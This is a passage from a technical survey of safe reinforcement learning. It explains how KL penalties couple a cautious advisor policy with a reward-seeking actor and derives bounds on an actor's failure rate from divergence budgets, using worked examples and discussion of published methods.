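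CVPO met the cost limit more reliably than the other off-policy methods while keeping its reward high. Compared with the on-policy methods, it reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer accumulated violations. Some of that gap must come from reusing data, so the off-policy comparison is a better test of the two-step update. The methods in that comparison used the same critic networks and differed mainly in how they updated the policy.

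During the last fifth of training, even the upper quartile of CVPO's cost was below the limit. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method satisfies the constraint in each state. That conclusion seems too strong, since the optimisation limits an average over states and up to a quarter of the recorded costs could still be above the limit.

Removing the limit on D(π_old‖π) led to violations on the task with a car and moving obstacles, and to lower reward on two others. This shows that small updates matter, but Liu and colleagues did not test the fit to q with the divergence reversed. The method takes more computation than its competitors because its first step involves an optimisation.

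### Experiments that compare the two directions

Direct comparisons are rare, and the ones below come from outside safe reinforcement learning. They measure reward or accuracy, not harm.

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated humanoid robots using a planner. At each step, the planner simulates many action sequences and produces a Gaussian distribution over the next action. A network called the prior learns to imitate the planner's stored distributions, and a KL penalty discourages the actor from departing from the prior. The stored distributions come from different stages of training, so they can differ for the same state.

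The prior was fitted using the KL divergence in each direction, with three training runs per setting. Minimising D(planner‖prior) gives a broad Gaussian that covers all the stored distributions, while minimising D(prior‖planner) gives one that favours a single distribution. When the penalty was weak, the broad prior helped the actor reach a stable solution sooner on a stair-climbing task. It hurt performance on a balancing task, where the robot needs precise, nearly deterministic control. The actor's penalty was D(actor‖prior) throughout, so the experiment compares only ways of fitting the prior.

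Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, reversed the divergence in the policy's own penalty. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, with each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. Ordinary training gradually removed words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning, from the model's output.

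To protect these words, Huang and colleagues build a reference from the model's own probabilities. They set tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability to zero and rescale the rest. The penalty applies only where the model chose a token that is among the least likely 1% in the batch, has a nonzero probability in the reference and belongs to an answer with a below-average score. With the penalty D(reference‖model), the model averaged 60.17% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.51% for the best competing method. Reversing the divergence gave clearly worse learning curves.

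Huang and colleagues argue that D(model‖reference) forces strict imitation of an imperfect reference. They may be right, but the filter makes the comparison uneven. If the filter removes tokens with a total probability of m, D(reference‖model) is −ln(1 − m), which is small. D(model‖reference) is infinite, because the model gives some probability to tokens that the reference excludes. The result therefore depends on how the software handles the reference's zero probabilities as well as on the direction of the divergence.

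Sanokowski and colleagues also compare their full method, FERPO, with REPPO, which uses the divergence in the opposite direction. Their final scores were close. FERPO scored 897.7 and REPPO 891.0 across 22 control tasks, and on four humanoid walking tasks they scored 33.22 and 34.63 respectively. The two methods also differ in how they use the critic and limit each update, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the direction.

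Software can also use a different direction from the one its designers intended. According to Serra-Gomez and colleagues, the paper on an earlier planning method, BMPC, describes minimising one divergence while its public code minimises the other, with a noticeable effect on performance. *EMA Policy Gradient* identifies a similar mismatch in GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. For an action sampled from the actor, GRPO estimates the divergence as

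w − 1 − ln w, with w = μ(a)/π(a).

The average of this estimate is D(π‖μ), but differentiating it with the sampled action held fixed gives, on average, the gradient of D(μ‖π). A designer could therefore monitor the divergence that rules out forbidden actions while training on the one that permits them. The paper corrects the gradient by including how changes in the actor's probabilities affect which actions it samples.

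### When one direction bounds the other

Sanokowski and colleagues show that, for Gaussian policies, a bound on D(μ‖π) that holds in every state also bounds D(π‖μ). The result also covers Gaussians squashed into a fixed range, which are common in robotics.

The size of the second limit can still be a problem. If both policies have the same standard deviation, the two divergences are equal. If they have the same mean but the actor's standard deviation is s times the advisor's, then

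D(μ‖π) = ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2,

D(π‖μ) = −ln s + s²/2 − 1/2.

For s = 3, the advisor-to-actor KL is 0.65 nats and the actor-to-advisor KL is 2.90 nats. For s = 10, they are 1.81 and 47.2 nats. A moderate limit on the advisor-to-actor KL can therefore allow a very large actor-to-advisor KL.

The bound exists because a Gaussian can adjust only its mean and spread, so it can't add a peak at a distant action while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. More flexible policies can add such a peak. Suppose the advisor μ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the actor π copies it 99% of the time but otherwise draws from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and mean 100. Then D(μ‖π) is about 0.01 nats and D(π‖μ) is about 50. Moving the second peak further away increases D(π‖μ) without limit, while D(μ‖π) stays at about 0.01.

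## Training the advisor and the actor on each other

SaGui's guide stops learning before the student starts on the real task. If the student later reaches states that the guide never visited, the guide's action probabilities there are only extrapolations by its neural network, but the KL penalty pulls the student towards them as strongly as in familiar states. The guide also has no information about the task, so among safe actions it can't favour those that are useful for it.

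Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, address both problems for a simulated car changing lanes on a highway. They call the advisor the teacher and the actor the student. The teacher learned in a simpler setting, where it was rewarded for the distance it covered. They warn that such a teacher may recommend actions that are safe but inefficient or that don't suit the new traffic, and that a student which imitates it too closely can't improve on it. They therefore vary how much the student relies on the teacher. The teacher takes over when the safety cost passes an adjustable threshold, its effect on the student's value estimates grows and shrinks with the Lagrange multiplier, and training gives less weight to teacher actions that don't match the student's own policy. The crash rate was 75% lower and the average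 speed 6.9% higher than with an ordinary Lagrangian method. However, the teacher itself never changes, so the method reduces the influence of bad advice but doesn't improve the advice.

An advisor can improve its advice by learning from the actor. If each failure in the workshop brings a punishment of −100, the expected punishments for *fast*, *careful* and *stop* are −10, −1 and 0. An advisor trained only to avoid punishment always stops. A penalty β · D(μ‖π) discourages it from departing from the partly trained actor, which chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With β = 2, the best advisor chooses *fast* 4% of the time, *careful* 62% and *stop* 34%. It chooses *careful* more often than *stop* only because the actor does. Its choices yield an average task reward of 4.10 at a risk of 1.0%, although it is not trained on task reward.

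The actor's recklessness passes to the advisor in the same way. With β = 5, the advisor goes *fast* 39% of the time and its risk is 4.3%.

Recent work on language-model agents also trains advisors on what the actor does. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) tries several pieces of advice from the same point in a half-finished task and compares how well the agent does after each. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains a small advisor to reproduce advice written by a teacher model. It chooses among versions of the advisor by how much each one improves the agent's score, not by how closely its advice matches the teacher's. In both papers the agent is the actor and stays fixed, so only the advisor learns.

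In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train both a conversation model and a second model that gives it feedback on safety. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on one set of test prompts, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on another. This is encouraging, because a safety advisor that ignored the task would probably have reduced unsafe answers by increasing refusals of harmless requests.

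Wang and Uchibe use KL penalties for this kind of two-way coupling, with their pain-avoiding policy in the role of advisor.

### Separate values for reward and pain

The method derives from MaxPain (Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour, 2017), which learns two value functions, one for reward and one for punishment. The first uses the ordinary Q-learning rule, but the second values a state by the worst available action instead of the best.

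The workshop shows why using the worst action makes sense. If the punishment side used the best action, the workshop would have a value of 0, because the robot can always stop. Harm would count only where the robot could no longer avoid it. With the worst action, the workshop has a value of −10, and places that lead to it get a discounted version of that value. In a maze, this rule gives low values to the area around each obstacle.

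Deep MaxPain added neural networks in 2018, and softDMP replaced the hard maximum and minimum with softer versions in 2024. According to Wang and Uchibe, the two sides in all of these methods learn largely independently, and the program combines them only to choose an action. KL-Coupled Policy Regularization instead uses each side's policy as the reference for the other.

The program first splits each step's reward R into

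r₊ = max(R, 0) and r₋ = min(R, 0).

The environment adds each step's rewards and damage into a total, R, before R is split into reward and punishment. If one step brings a reward of 10 and damage worth −4, R is 6 and the punishment side receives nothing. A designer therefore has to make sure that harmful steps have a negative total.

In the notation of actor and advisor, with β₊ and β₋ for the two KL coefficients, the objectives are

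J₊(π) = expected Σₜ γᵗ ( r₊ − β₊ · D(π‖μ) ), which the actor π maximises,

J₋(ν) = expected Σₜ γᵗ ( r₋ + β₋ · D(ν‖π) ), which a third policy ν *minimises*.

Minimising r₋ means looking for punishment, so ν is a pain-seeking policy. Its KL term discourages it from straying far from the actor, so it looks for the harm that lies close to the actor's own behaviour. (Wang and Uchibe write the coefficients as 1/η⁺ and 1/η⁻ and give η⁻ a negative sign, which produces the plus sign here.)

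Both problems have the closed-form solution that applies to any KL penalty with a fixed reference:

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp( Q₊(s,a)/β₊ ),

ν(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( −Q₋(s,a)/β₋ ).

Q₋ is zero or negative, so ν favours painful actions. The advisor comes from reversing the sign in the exponent:

μ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( Q₋(s,a)/β₋ ).

This is also the policy that maximises the average of Q₋ minus β₋ · D(μ‖π) in a single state. The coupling therefore uses the divergence in both directions, with the actor penalised by D(π‖μ) and the advisor by D(μ‖π). Each penalty puts the learner's own policy first, so if either policy gives an action zero probability, the other must do so too.

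### What each side learns from the other

The coupling also changes the values. The training targets are

y₊ = r₊ + γ · β₊ · ln Σ_a′ μ(a′|s′) · exp( Q₊(s′,a′)/β₊ ),

y₋ = r₋ − γ · β₋ · ln Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) · exp( −Q₋(s′,a′)/β₋ ).

The first is the soft maximum of an actor with a KL penalty. The second is a soft minimum weighted by the actor's probabilities, which is how the advisor learns from the actor. Suppose the robot is about to enter the workshop and β₋ is 5. If the actor's probabilities there are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the soft minimum is −9.08. If they are 0.02, 0.58 and 0.40, it is −1.14. MaxPain's hard minimum is −10 in both cases. The coupled advisor therefore steers the robot away from the workshop if the actor would act recklessly there, but only slightly discourages entry if the actor would act carefully.

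This makes the advice more relevant, but it also makes the advisor's estimate of danger out of date whenever the actor changes quickly. Harm from an action the actor has almost stopped taking has little weight in the target. If the actor later returns to that action, the advisor has to learn about the danger again.

To collect data, the program softens the policies with a temperature τ, raising their unnormalised probabilities to the power 1/τ. A very high τ makes every action equally likely, and τ = 1 restores the original policies. The robot then draws its action from

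w · (softened actor) + (1 − w) · (softened advisor).

This is a weighted average, unlike the product in Plisnier and colleagues' method, so neither policy can rule out an action on its own. With w = 0.5, if the actor chooses *fast* 80% of the time and the advisor chooses it 2% of the time, the robot goes *fast* in 41% of crossings. Multiplying the same policies gave 13%.

The program also keeps two stores of experience, one for training Q₋ and one for training Q₊. For each executed action, it compares the action's probability under the pain-seeking policy with its probability under the actor. If the pain-seeking policy was relatively more likely to take the action, the step goes into the Q₋ store. Otherwise, it goes into the Q₊ store. Without this split, the cautious policy dominates data collection and leaves too few painful examples for Q₋ to learn from.

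### Why repeated updates concentrate the policies

A KL penalty normally keeps a policy from becoming too sharply focused on one action. When two policies serve as each other's reference, repeated updates can have the opposite effect. Wang and Uchibe observe this effect in their experiments but don't derive it, although the derivation from their formulas takes only one line.

Hold the values Q₊ and Q₋ fixed. In each round, update the actor from the current advisor, then the advisor from the new actor. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

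new μ(a) ∝ old μ(a) · exp( S(a) ), with S(a) = Q₊(a)/β₊ + Q₋(a)/β₋.

After n rounds, the advisor's probabilities are proportional to its original ones times exp(n · S(a)). Each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the same factor, so all of the advisor's probability ends up on the action with the highest S, and so does the actor's. If both KL coefficients are β, n rounds have the same effect as one round with β/n. A larger coefficient slows this concentration but doesn't stop it.

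The two formulas can hold at once only if S is equal for every action the policies use. Apart from exact ties, this means both policies must always take the same action. Such a pair satisfies the formulas even if that action is *fast*. The divergence between the policies is then zero in both directions, so perfect agreement with the advisor is not evidence of safety.

Updating both policies at the same time, each from the other's previous version, only halves the speed. The deep version of the method updates them this way.

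With accurate values, the concentration does little harm. In the workshop with β₊ = β₋ = 5, S is 0 for *fast*, 1 for *careful* and 0 for *stop*, so both policies settle on *careful*. The concentration causes trouble early in training. Suppose the robot has good estimates of reward but hasn't recorded any failures, so all its punishment estimates are zero. The advisor's policy is then identical to the actor's. Starting from equal probabilities, both policies go *fast* 99.97% of the time after ten rounds. Once the punishment estimates become accurate, the odds of *fast* over *careful* fall by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 per round, so the two actions take eight rounds to become equally likely. After 100 rounds without recorded failures, they would take 80 rounds.

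In real training the values change too, which can make the problem worse. The actor's probabilities appear in y₋, so a concentrated actor also slows the spread of the punishment estimates that would correct it.

### Softening towards uniform

Wang and Uchibe deal with this by mixing each reference policy with a uniform policy, which is given weight ε. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* applies the same formula to its fixed advisor to keep the divergence finite. Here the mixing also limits how much preference one policy can pass to the other in each round.

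The table repeats the workshop example with and without softening.

| Actor's probability of going *fast* | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| after ten rounds with no failures recorded | 99.97% | 80% |
| two rounds after the punishment estimates become accurate | 99.8% | 41% |
| in the long run | 0% | 34% |

The softened pair corrects its mistake much faster, but it never settles completely on *careful* because the uniform part of the reference keeps *fast* available at a low penalty. In the long run, its actor's risk is 4.0%, compared with 1% for the pair without softening. A designer could reduce ε during training, but Wang and Uchibe set it by hand and leave automatic adjustment to future work.

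Entropy offers another way to stop the accumulation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a single policy whose reference is its own previous version. Its objective includes a KL penalty and an entropy bonus with weight α, and solving it gives

new π(a|s) ∝ old π(a|s)^(1−ω) · exp( ω · Q(s,a)/α ),

where ω lies between 0 and 1. Because the exponent on the old policy is below 1, old preferences fade. With ω = 0.5, a preference from ten updates ago keeps about a thousandth of its original weight. If the values stay fixed, the policy approaches exp(Q/α), suitably normalised, and goes no further. An exponent like this would stop the accumulation in a coupled pair as well. Wang and Uchibe's temperature introduces one, but only in the policy that collects data.

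Existing convergence proofs don't show whether a coupled pair will behave well. Serra-Gomez and colleagues prove that KL-regularised training reaches the best policy if the set of actions is finite, but they assume a fixed reference. Wang and Uchibe don't prove the same result for two moving references.

### Mazes and a simulated robot

Wang and Uchibe first tested the coupling in small grid mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each collision. In a 9 × 9 maze, they trained a goal-seeking and a pain-avoiding policy separately, then retrained each side with the other's frozen policy as its reference. As the KL coefficient increased, the goal-seeking policy shifted from short routes close to the walls to more cautious ones, while the pain-avoiding policy became more goal-directed. This is a clean test of the KL penalty, but it involves no mutual training because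 the references were frozen.

When the advisor and the actor learned together without softening, the agent concentrated early on shortcuts and the punishment values hardly spread from the obstacles. With softening at ε = 0.3, both kinds of value spread further and the agent kept a better distance from obstacles. Averaged over five runs, ε between 0.3 and 0.6 gave a better balance of path length and collisions, and the benefit was greatest when the coupling was strong. This fits the derivation at least in part. Without softening, concentration would happen at any coupling strength, but a strong penalty makes a bad reference harder to depart from.

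In a larger maze with three rooms, strongly coupled agents with a single store of experience, or with none, often fell back into the shortcut behaviour. Separate stores prevented this. They left the reward values almost unchanged and gave a much more detailed map of punishment.

The main experiment used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in three mazes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 5, and each collision carried a penalty of 0.5. Each method had five runs.

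| Method | What it learns | Outcome in the mazes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | one value, hard maximum | longest paths and most collisions |
| SQL | one value, uniform reference | fewer collisions than DQN, but cautious, long paths |
| softDMP | separate reward and pain values, uniform reference | fast early drop in collisions; short paths but variable safety in the hardest maze |
| coupled method | separate values, each policy the other's reference | slower start; competitive paths and steadier collision rates |

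Wang and Uchibe conclude that coupling mainly improves stability rather than speed. They suggest, reasonably, that this may be because the punishment side in softDMP can influence the robot's actions but not what the reward side learns, whereas coupling lets it influence both.

The robot experiment gives it only limited support. The coupled method did best with η = 1,000 and ε = 0.6, so β₊ was 0.001 and 60% of each reference was uniform. If the robot has five actions, the softened advisor gives each of them a probability of at least 0.12. The penalty for ignoring the advice completely is then at most 0.001 · ln(1/0.12), or about 0.002 per step, while the reward for reaching the goal is 5. A penalty this small can change the choice only between actions with nearly equal reward values, as may happen far from the goal or early in training.

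softDMP's penalty was ten times weaker still, with η = 10,000, a setting taken from earlier work. The comparison therefore changes the strength of the penalty as well as its reference. Setting ε = 1 in the coupled method, which makes both references uniform, while keeping η = 1,000 would have separated the two effects. It would also have helped to include a constrained method with an explicit limit on collisions, since none of the four has one.

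With both softDMP and the coupled method, the robot in these mazes also chose its actions by combining the two sides' values directly rather than sampling from the averaged policies. Any benefit from the coupling must therefore have come from its effect on the values.

Wang and Uchibe claim no hard safety guarantee, since their agent has to fail in order to learn. Collisions are acceptable for a simulated TurtleBot, but a designer who can't accept them would also need one of the hand-over rules, or an advisor that has already learned about harm elsewhere. So far, the method handles only discrete actions.

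### A safe agent that corrects an unsafe one

In two-way coupling, the actor has to follow an advisor that is still learning. A dual-agent method for robot control avoids this by letting the reward-seeking policy, called the baseline agent, ignore safety. The baseline can learn with any standard algorithm, or it can be an existing policy or a conventional controller that doesn't learn. A second policy, the safe agent, imitates the baseline while learning to meet the safety constraints. The two agents can train at the same time from a shared store of experience.

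The safe agent has the advisor's aims, but it is also the policy the designer eventually wants to use. Imitating the baseline teaches it useful behaviour, just as imitating the actor did for the workshop advisor. Because the baseline is never trained to imitate the safe agent, repeated updates can't make the two push each other towards a shared mistake, though the safe agent can still inherit the baseline's mistakes.

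In tests on difficult locomotion and manipulation tasks, the method did better on safety than leading safe reinforcement learning algorithms. It could learn both policies from scratch or produce a cautious version of an existing unsafe policy, and correcting a policy took far fewer interactions than training a safe one from scratch. Correcting an existing policy also seems more promising for a physical robot, because a baseline that learns from scratch on the real machine causes the accidents the safe agent is meant to avoid, unless something else restricts its exploration.

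### Pushing the actor away from an adversary

Wang and Uchibe use their pain-seeking policy to train the advisor. *SAAC*, by Yannis Flet-Berliac and Debabrota Basu (2022), uses a similar policy to train the actor directly. It trains an adversary to break the safety constraint and adds a repulsion term that rewards the actor for differing from the adversary. The adversary can be defined differently for each risk measure, so the same scheme covers a limit on variance or a measure similar to CVaR.

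The two ideas are closer than they look. Multiplying Wang and Uchibe's formulas for μ and ν cancels the punishment values and gives

μ(a) ∝ π(a)² / ν(a),

so their advisor also avoids an action in proportion to the adversary's preference for it. The difference is that their advisor stays tied to the actor, whereas pure repulsion gives the actor no particular policy to move towards.

Suppose the workshop's actor receives a bonus of β · D(π‖ν), plus SAC's usual entropy bonus with weight κ. If κ is greater than β, the best policy is

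π(a) ∝ exp( (r(a) − β · ln ν(a)) / (κ − β) ).

With κ = 4 and no adversary, the actor goes *fast* 69% of the time. Adding an adversary with β = 2 and probabilities of 0.90 for *fast*, 0.08 for *careful* and 0.02 for *stop* lowers this to 35%, and the actor goes *careful* 54% of the time. If β is greater than κ, the objective no longer favours randomness, and the best policy puts all its probability on one action.

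Repulsion from an adversary can reward unsafe actions, a weakness that attraction to a safe advisor doesn't have. The bonus for an action grows without limit as the adversary's probability of choosing it approaches zero, whether or not the action is safe. If a robot can fall off either side of a bridge and the adversary always falls off the left, the repulsion term rewards falling off the right. The adversary therefore needs enough randomness to cover all the ways of causing harm.

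Flet-Berliac and Basu tested SAAC on simulated continuous-control tasks. It learned faster and broke the safety constraints less often than both SAC and risk-averse methods that estimate the whole distribution of returns.

### Preparing for the worst action

An advisor that learns from the actor's current behaviour may be unprepared when that behaviour changes. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) train their advisor against the worst action the actor could take, without using a KL penalty. Two controllers act at every step. The regular controller minimises running costs, and the emergency controller tries to keep the system within a set of safe states.

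The emergency controller maximises a long-run survival rate. Suppose a robot on a table is either in the middle or near the edge. From the middle it stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge it returns to the middle with probability 0.5, stays at the edge with probability 0.3 and falls off with probability 0.2. Over a long time, the chance that the robot is still on the table shrinks by a factor Λ per step, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix

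0.9  0.1

0.5  0.3

and equals about 0.974. The emergency controller chooses its actions to make Λ as large as possible when the regular controller's actions make it as small as possible.

The regular controller then learns in an altered version of the environment, which describes how the robot moves given that it never falls. The altered probability of moving from state i to state j is

p̂(j|i) = p(j|i) · e(j) / ( Λ · e(i) ),

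where e is the eigenvector that belongs to Λ and measures how good each state is for long-run survival. Here e is 1 for the middle and 0.74 for the edge. A robot at the edge now returns to the middle with probability 0.69 and stays with probability 0.31. The chance of falling has gone.

Each controller's training depends on the other's behaviour. To prevent them from constantly readjusting to each other, the emergency controller learns on a faster timescale, so the regular one can be trained as if the emergency controller's behaviour were settled. Lin and colleagues prove that the combined algorithm converges. They tested it in a grid world and on a driving task from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks.

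The drawback is that the regular controller's objective counts only running costs, measured as if the robot never fell. This does little to discourage dangerous actions with low running costs, so the protection depends on the emergency controller. The proof also assumes that the robot can get from any safe state to any other, whatever the two controllers do, which excludes robots that can stop for good.

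### Pessimism about estimates

Some pairs of policies resemble an actor and a cautious advisor but are not designed to prevent harm. In *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, Nauman and Cygan train an optimistic policy to explore and a pessimistic one to learn from, because a critic's value estimates may be wrong. Algorithms such as SAC commonly train two critics and use the lower estimate, which keeps the policy from favouring actions whose values are overestimated.

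Nauman and Cygan give this habit a basis in economics. They show that a pessimistic policy maximises a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that someone averse to risk would accept in place of an uncertain one. With an exponential utility function of strength k, the certainty equivalent of an uncertain value X is

−(1/k) · ln E[ exp(−k · X) ].

If an action's value is equally likely to be 10 or 6, the average is 8, but a pessimistic policy with k = 0.5 uses a certainty equivalent of 7.13. An optimistic policy with k = -0.5 uses 8.87, so it tries uncertain actions that the pessimistic one avoids. Keeping the two policies separate lets the agent explore optimistically without making its value estimates optimistic. On simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, this separation improved learning speed and final performance.

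In the workshop, a robot that has gone *fast* thousands of times has a precise estimate of its average reward, 10. The two critics' estimates match, so the certainty equivalent is also 10, and the pessimistic policy chooses *fast*, with a failure risk of 10%. If the robot has rarely tried *careful*, pessimism makes that action look even worse. The formula has the form of the entropic risk measure, but a designer who wants to limit harm with it has to apply it to the damage from failures rather than to uncertainty about reward.

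## How much risk a bounded divergence allows

In the workshop we can calculate the actor's risk exactly, because we know how often each action fails. A designer usually knows less, perhaps only how often the advisor fails and how far the actor departs from it. Those two numbers are enough to calculate an upper bound on how often the actor fails, but the bound depends heavily on the direction of the divergence and the length of the episode.

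### From single steps to whole episodes

In this example, a robot passes up to three junctions. A right turn at any of them leads to the exit and ends the episode, while three left turns make the robot fall into a quarry. If the robot follows the advisor, it turns left 10% of the time at each junction, so it falls into the quarry in 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.1% of episodes.

The probability of a whole episode under the actor is

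P_π = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

The factors written p belong to the environment and are the same for both policies. They cancel when we divide by the advisor's probability for the same episode, which leaves

ln(P_π/P_μ) = Σₜ ln( π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ) ).

Averaging this over the actor's episodes gives the whole-episode divergence:

D(P_π‖P_μ) = E_π[ Σₜ D(π‖μ) in state sₜ ].

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The average is over the states that the first-named policy visits, so over a whole episode D(π‖μ) covers the states the actor visits, while D(μ‖π) covers only those the advisor visits.

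Suppose the actor turns left 90% of the time and the advisor 10%. At each junction, D(π‖μ) and D(μ‖π) are then both 1.76 nats. The actor reaches the second junction in 90% of episodes and the third in 81%, so its whole-episode D(π‖μ) is 1.76 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 4.76 nats. The advisor reaches them in only 10% and 1% of episodes, so the whole-episode D(μ‖π) is 1.76 · 1.11 = 1.95 nats. The actor falls into the quarry in 73% of episodes, and many of the turns that take it there happen at junctions the advisor rarely reaches.

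The whole-episode D(π‖μ) gives a better safety bound than D(μ‖π), but it is harder to estimate. Estimating it directly requires running the actor, in a simulator or for real, because recordings of the advisor leave out the states that only the actor reaches.

### From divergence to failure probability

Now sort all possible episodes into two groups, failures and successes. Let f_π and f_μ be the actor's and the advisor's failure probabilities. Sorting throws away detail, and the data-processing inequality states that throwing away detail can never increase a KL divergence. The divergence between the two failure probabilities is therefore no larger than the divergence between the full episodes:

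f_π · ln(f_π/f_μ) + (1 − f_π) · ln( (1 − f_π)/(1 − f_μ) ) ≤ D(P_π‖P_μ).

For the advisor-to-actor KL, f_π and f_μ swap places on the left side of the inequality. In either case, the bound is the largest f_π that satisfies the inequality.

If an advisor fails in 0.1% of episodes and the divergence budget is 0.1 nats for the whole episode, the actor can fail in at most 3.7% of episodes when the budget limits D(π‖μ), and in up to 10% when it limits D(μ‖π). The last column of the table uses Pinsker's inequality, which gives a simpler but weaker bound.

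| Whole-episode budget in nats | Limit from D(π‖μ) | Limit from D(μ‖π) | Limit from Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 22% | 64% | 71% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.3% | none |
| 10 | none | 99.996% | none |

The two directions differ because D(μ‖π) weights failures by the advisor's failure rate, which is only 0.1%. It therefore depends almost entirely on how much rarer successes have become, and a drop in the success rate from 99.9% to 90% adds only about 0.1 nats. D(π‖μ) weights failures by the actor's failure rate instead. When that rate is 3.7%, failures are 37 times as common as under the advisor, and the logarithm of 37 is weighted by 3.7%.

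Making the advisor safer helps less than we might expect. If the advisor fails in one episode in a million instead of one in a thousand, a bound of 0.1 nats on D(π‖μ) limits the actor's failure rate to 1.2% instead of 3.7%. The same bound on D(μ‖π) limits it to 9.5% instead of 10.0%. The designer also has to establish the advisor's failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 test episodes without a failure.

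Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the two failure probabilities directly:

|f_π − f_μ| ≤ √(D/2).

With D = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.224, so the actor can fail in up to 22.5% of episodes. The inequality is the same for both directions of the KL divergence and does not depend on how rare the advisor's failures are. Even for an advisor that never fails, it allows a failure rate of 22.4%, although a finite D(π‖μ) then guarantees that the actor never fails either. Above 2 nats the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound no longer limits the failure rate. An inequality related to Pinsker's replaces √(D/2) with √(1 − e^(−D)), which is always below 1 and is tighter above about 1.6 nats. *Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) uses the smaller of a square-root bound and an exponential one to limit how far a policy can move in one update. The exponential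 form is of little use for safety, since at 5 nats it still allows a failure rate of 99.8%.

The data-processing bound is a worst case. To reach it, an actor has to make every kind of failure more common by the same factor and change nothing else about the mix of episodes. Most actors can't do this and have no reason to. In the workshop with β = 5, the KL-penalised actor has a divergence of 0.15 nats from an advisor with a risk of 0.78%. The bound allows a risk of about 9%, but the actor's risk is 1.4% because much of the divergence comes from going *careful* instead of stopping.

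### What happens in long episodes

A limit of 0.1 nats per step is much looser than 0.1 nats per episode, because over 100 steps the total can reach 10 nats. If the advisor's failure rate f_μ is 0.1%, an actor that fails every time has a divergence from the advisor of at least ln(1/f_μ) = ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats. A limit on D(π‖μ) above that figure, such as 10 nats, does not rule out any failure rate.

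The robot at the junctions reaches this point exactly. If the actor always turns left, its divergence is ln(10) = 2.30 nats at each junction and 6.9 nats in total, and the robot falls into the quarry every time.

Small departures can also add up. Suppose one action is fatal at every step of a 100-step episode, and the advisor takes it about once in 100,000 steps, which again gives it a failure rate of 0.1% per episode. An actor that uses its whole allowance of 0.1 nats per step on that action takes it 1.6% of the time and fails in about 79% of episodes.

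To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% with the same advisor, the divergence over the whole episode can be at most 0.014 nats. Spread evenly over 100 steps, that is 0.00014 nats per step. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation, the actor's average action can then differ from the advisor's by at most about 1.7% of that standard deviation. The actor can hardly do anything new within this limit unless it matches the advisor almost everywhere and diverges only at a few important decisions.

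### The bound on discounted cost

When harm accumulates instead of ending the episode, the designer needs a bound on cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove one that holds for any two policies. With the actor and the advisor in those places, it becomes

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(μ) + E/(1 − γ) + γ · A · √(2D) / (1 − γ)².

D is the average of D(π‖μ) over the states that the advisor visits, with later states discounted. E is the average extra cost, in those same states, of taking one of the actor's actions and then following the advisor. A is the largest magnitude of this extra cost in any state.

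This combines the two earlier cases. The divergence is averaged over the actor's actions in states the advisor visits, so a designer can estimate it from recordings of the advisor before the actor has controlled the robot. In exchange, this requires the last term, which allows for states that only the actor reaches. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) adds up the cost over the episode. The other accounts for the effect of a different action on later states, which lets the two policies' paths keep drifting apart until the episode ends.

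With an average divergence of 0.01 nats, the last term is about 13 · A for γ = 0.9, 1,400 · A for γ = 0.99 and 141,000 · A for γ = 0.999. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the total cannot exceed 10, 100 and 1,000 in those cases. A horizon ten times longer therefore increases the possible harm tenfold, but the bound about a hundredfold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound for their conservative critic has the same weakness. A is also hard to know because it depends on the worst state, which may never have been visited.

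Achiam and colleagues use the result to compare a policy with its own previous version. In principle, an update that includes the whole square-root term in its cost constraint never breaks the limit d, provided the initial policy is within it. They point out that the penalty on divergence is so steep for discount factors near 1 that the policy might hardly move. Their practical algorithm, CPO, therefore leaves the term out and instead keeps the average divergence from the previous policy below a fixed δ. The guarantee becomes weaker:

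J_c(new policy) ≤ d + γ · A · √(2δ) / (1 − γ)².

CPO measures the current policy's cost at every update and compares it with the same d, so the excess over d doesn't accumulate as long as each update has a solution. A fixed advisor doesn't provide this correction, but it also doesn't require measuring the cost of an unsafe actor.

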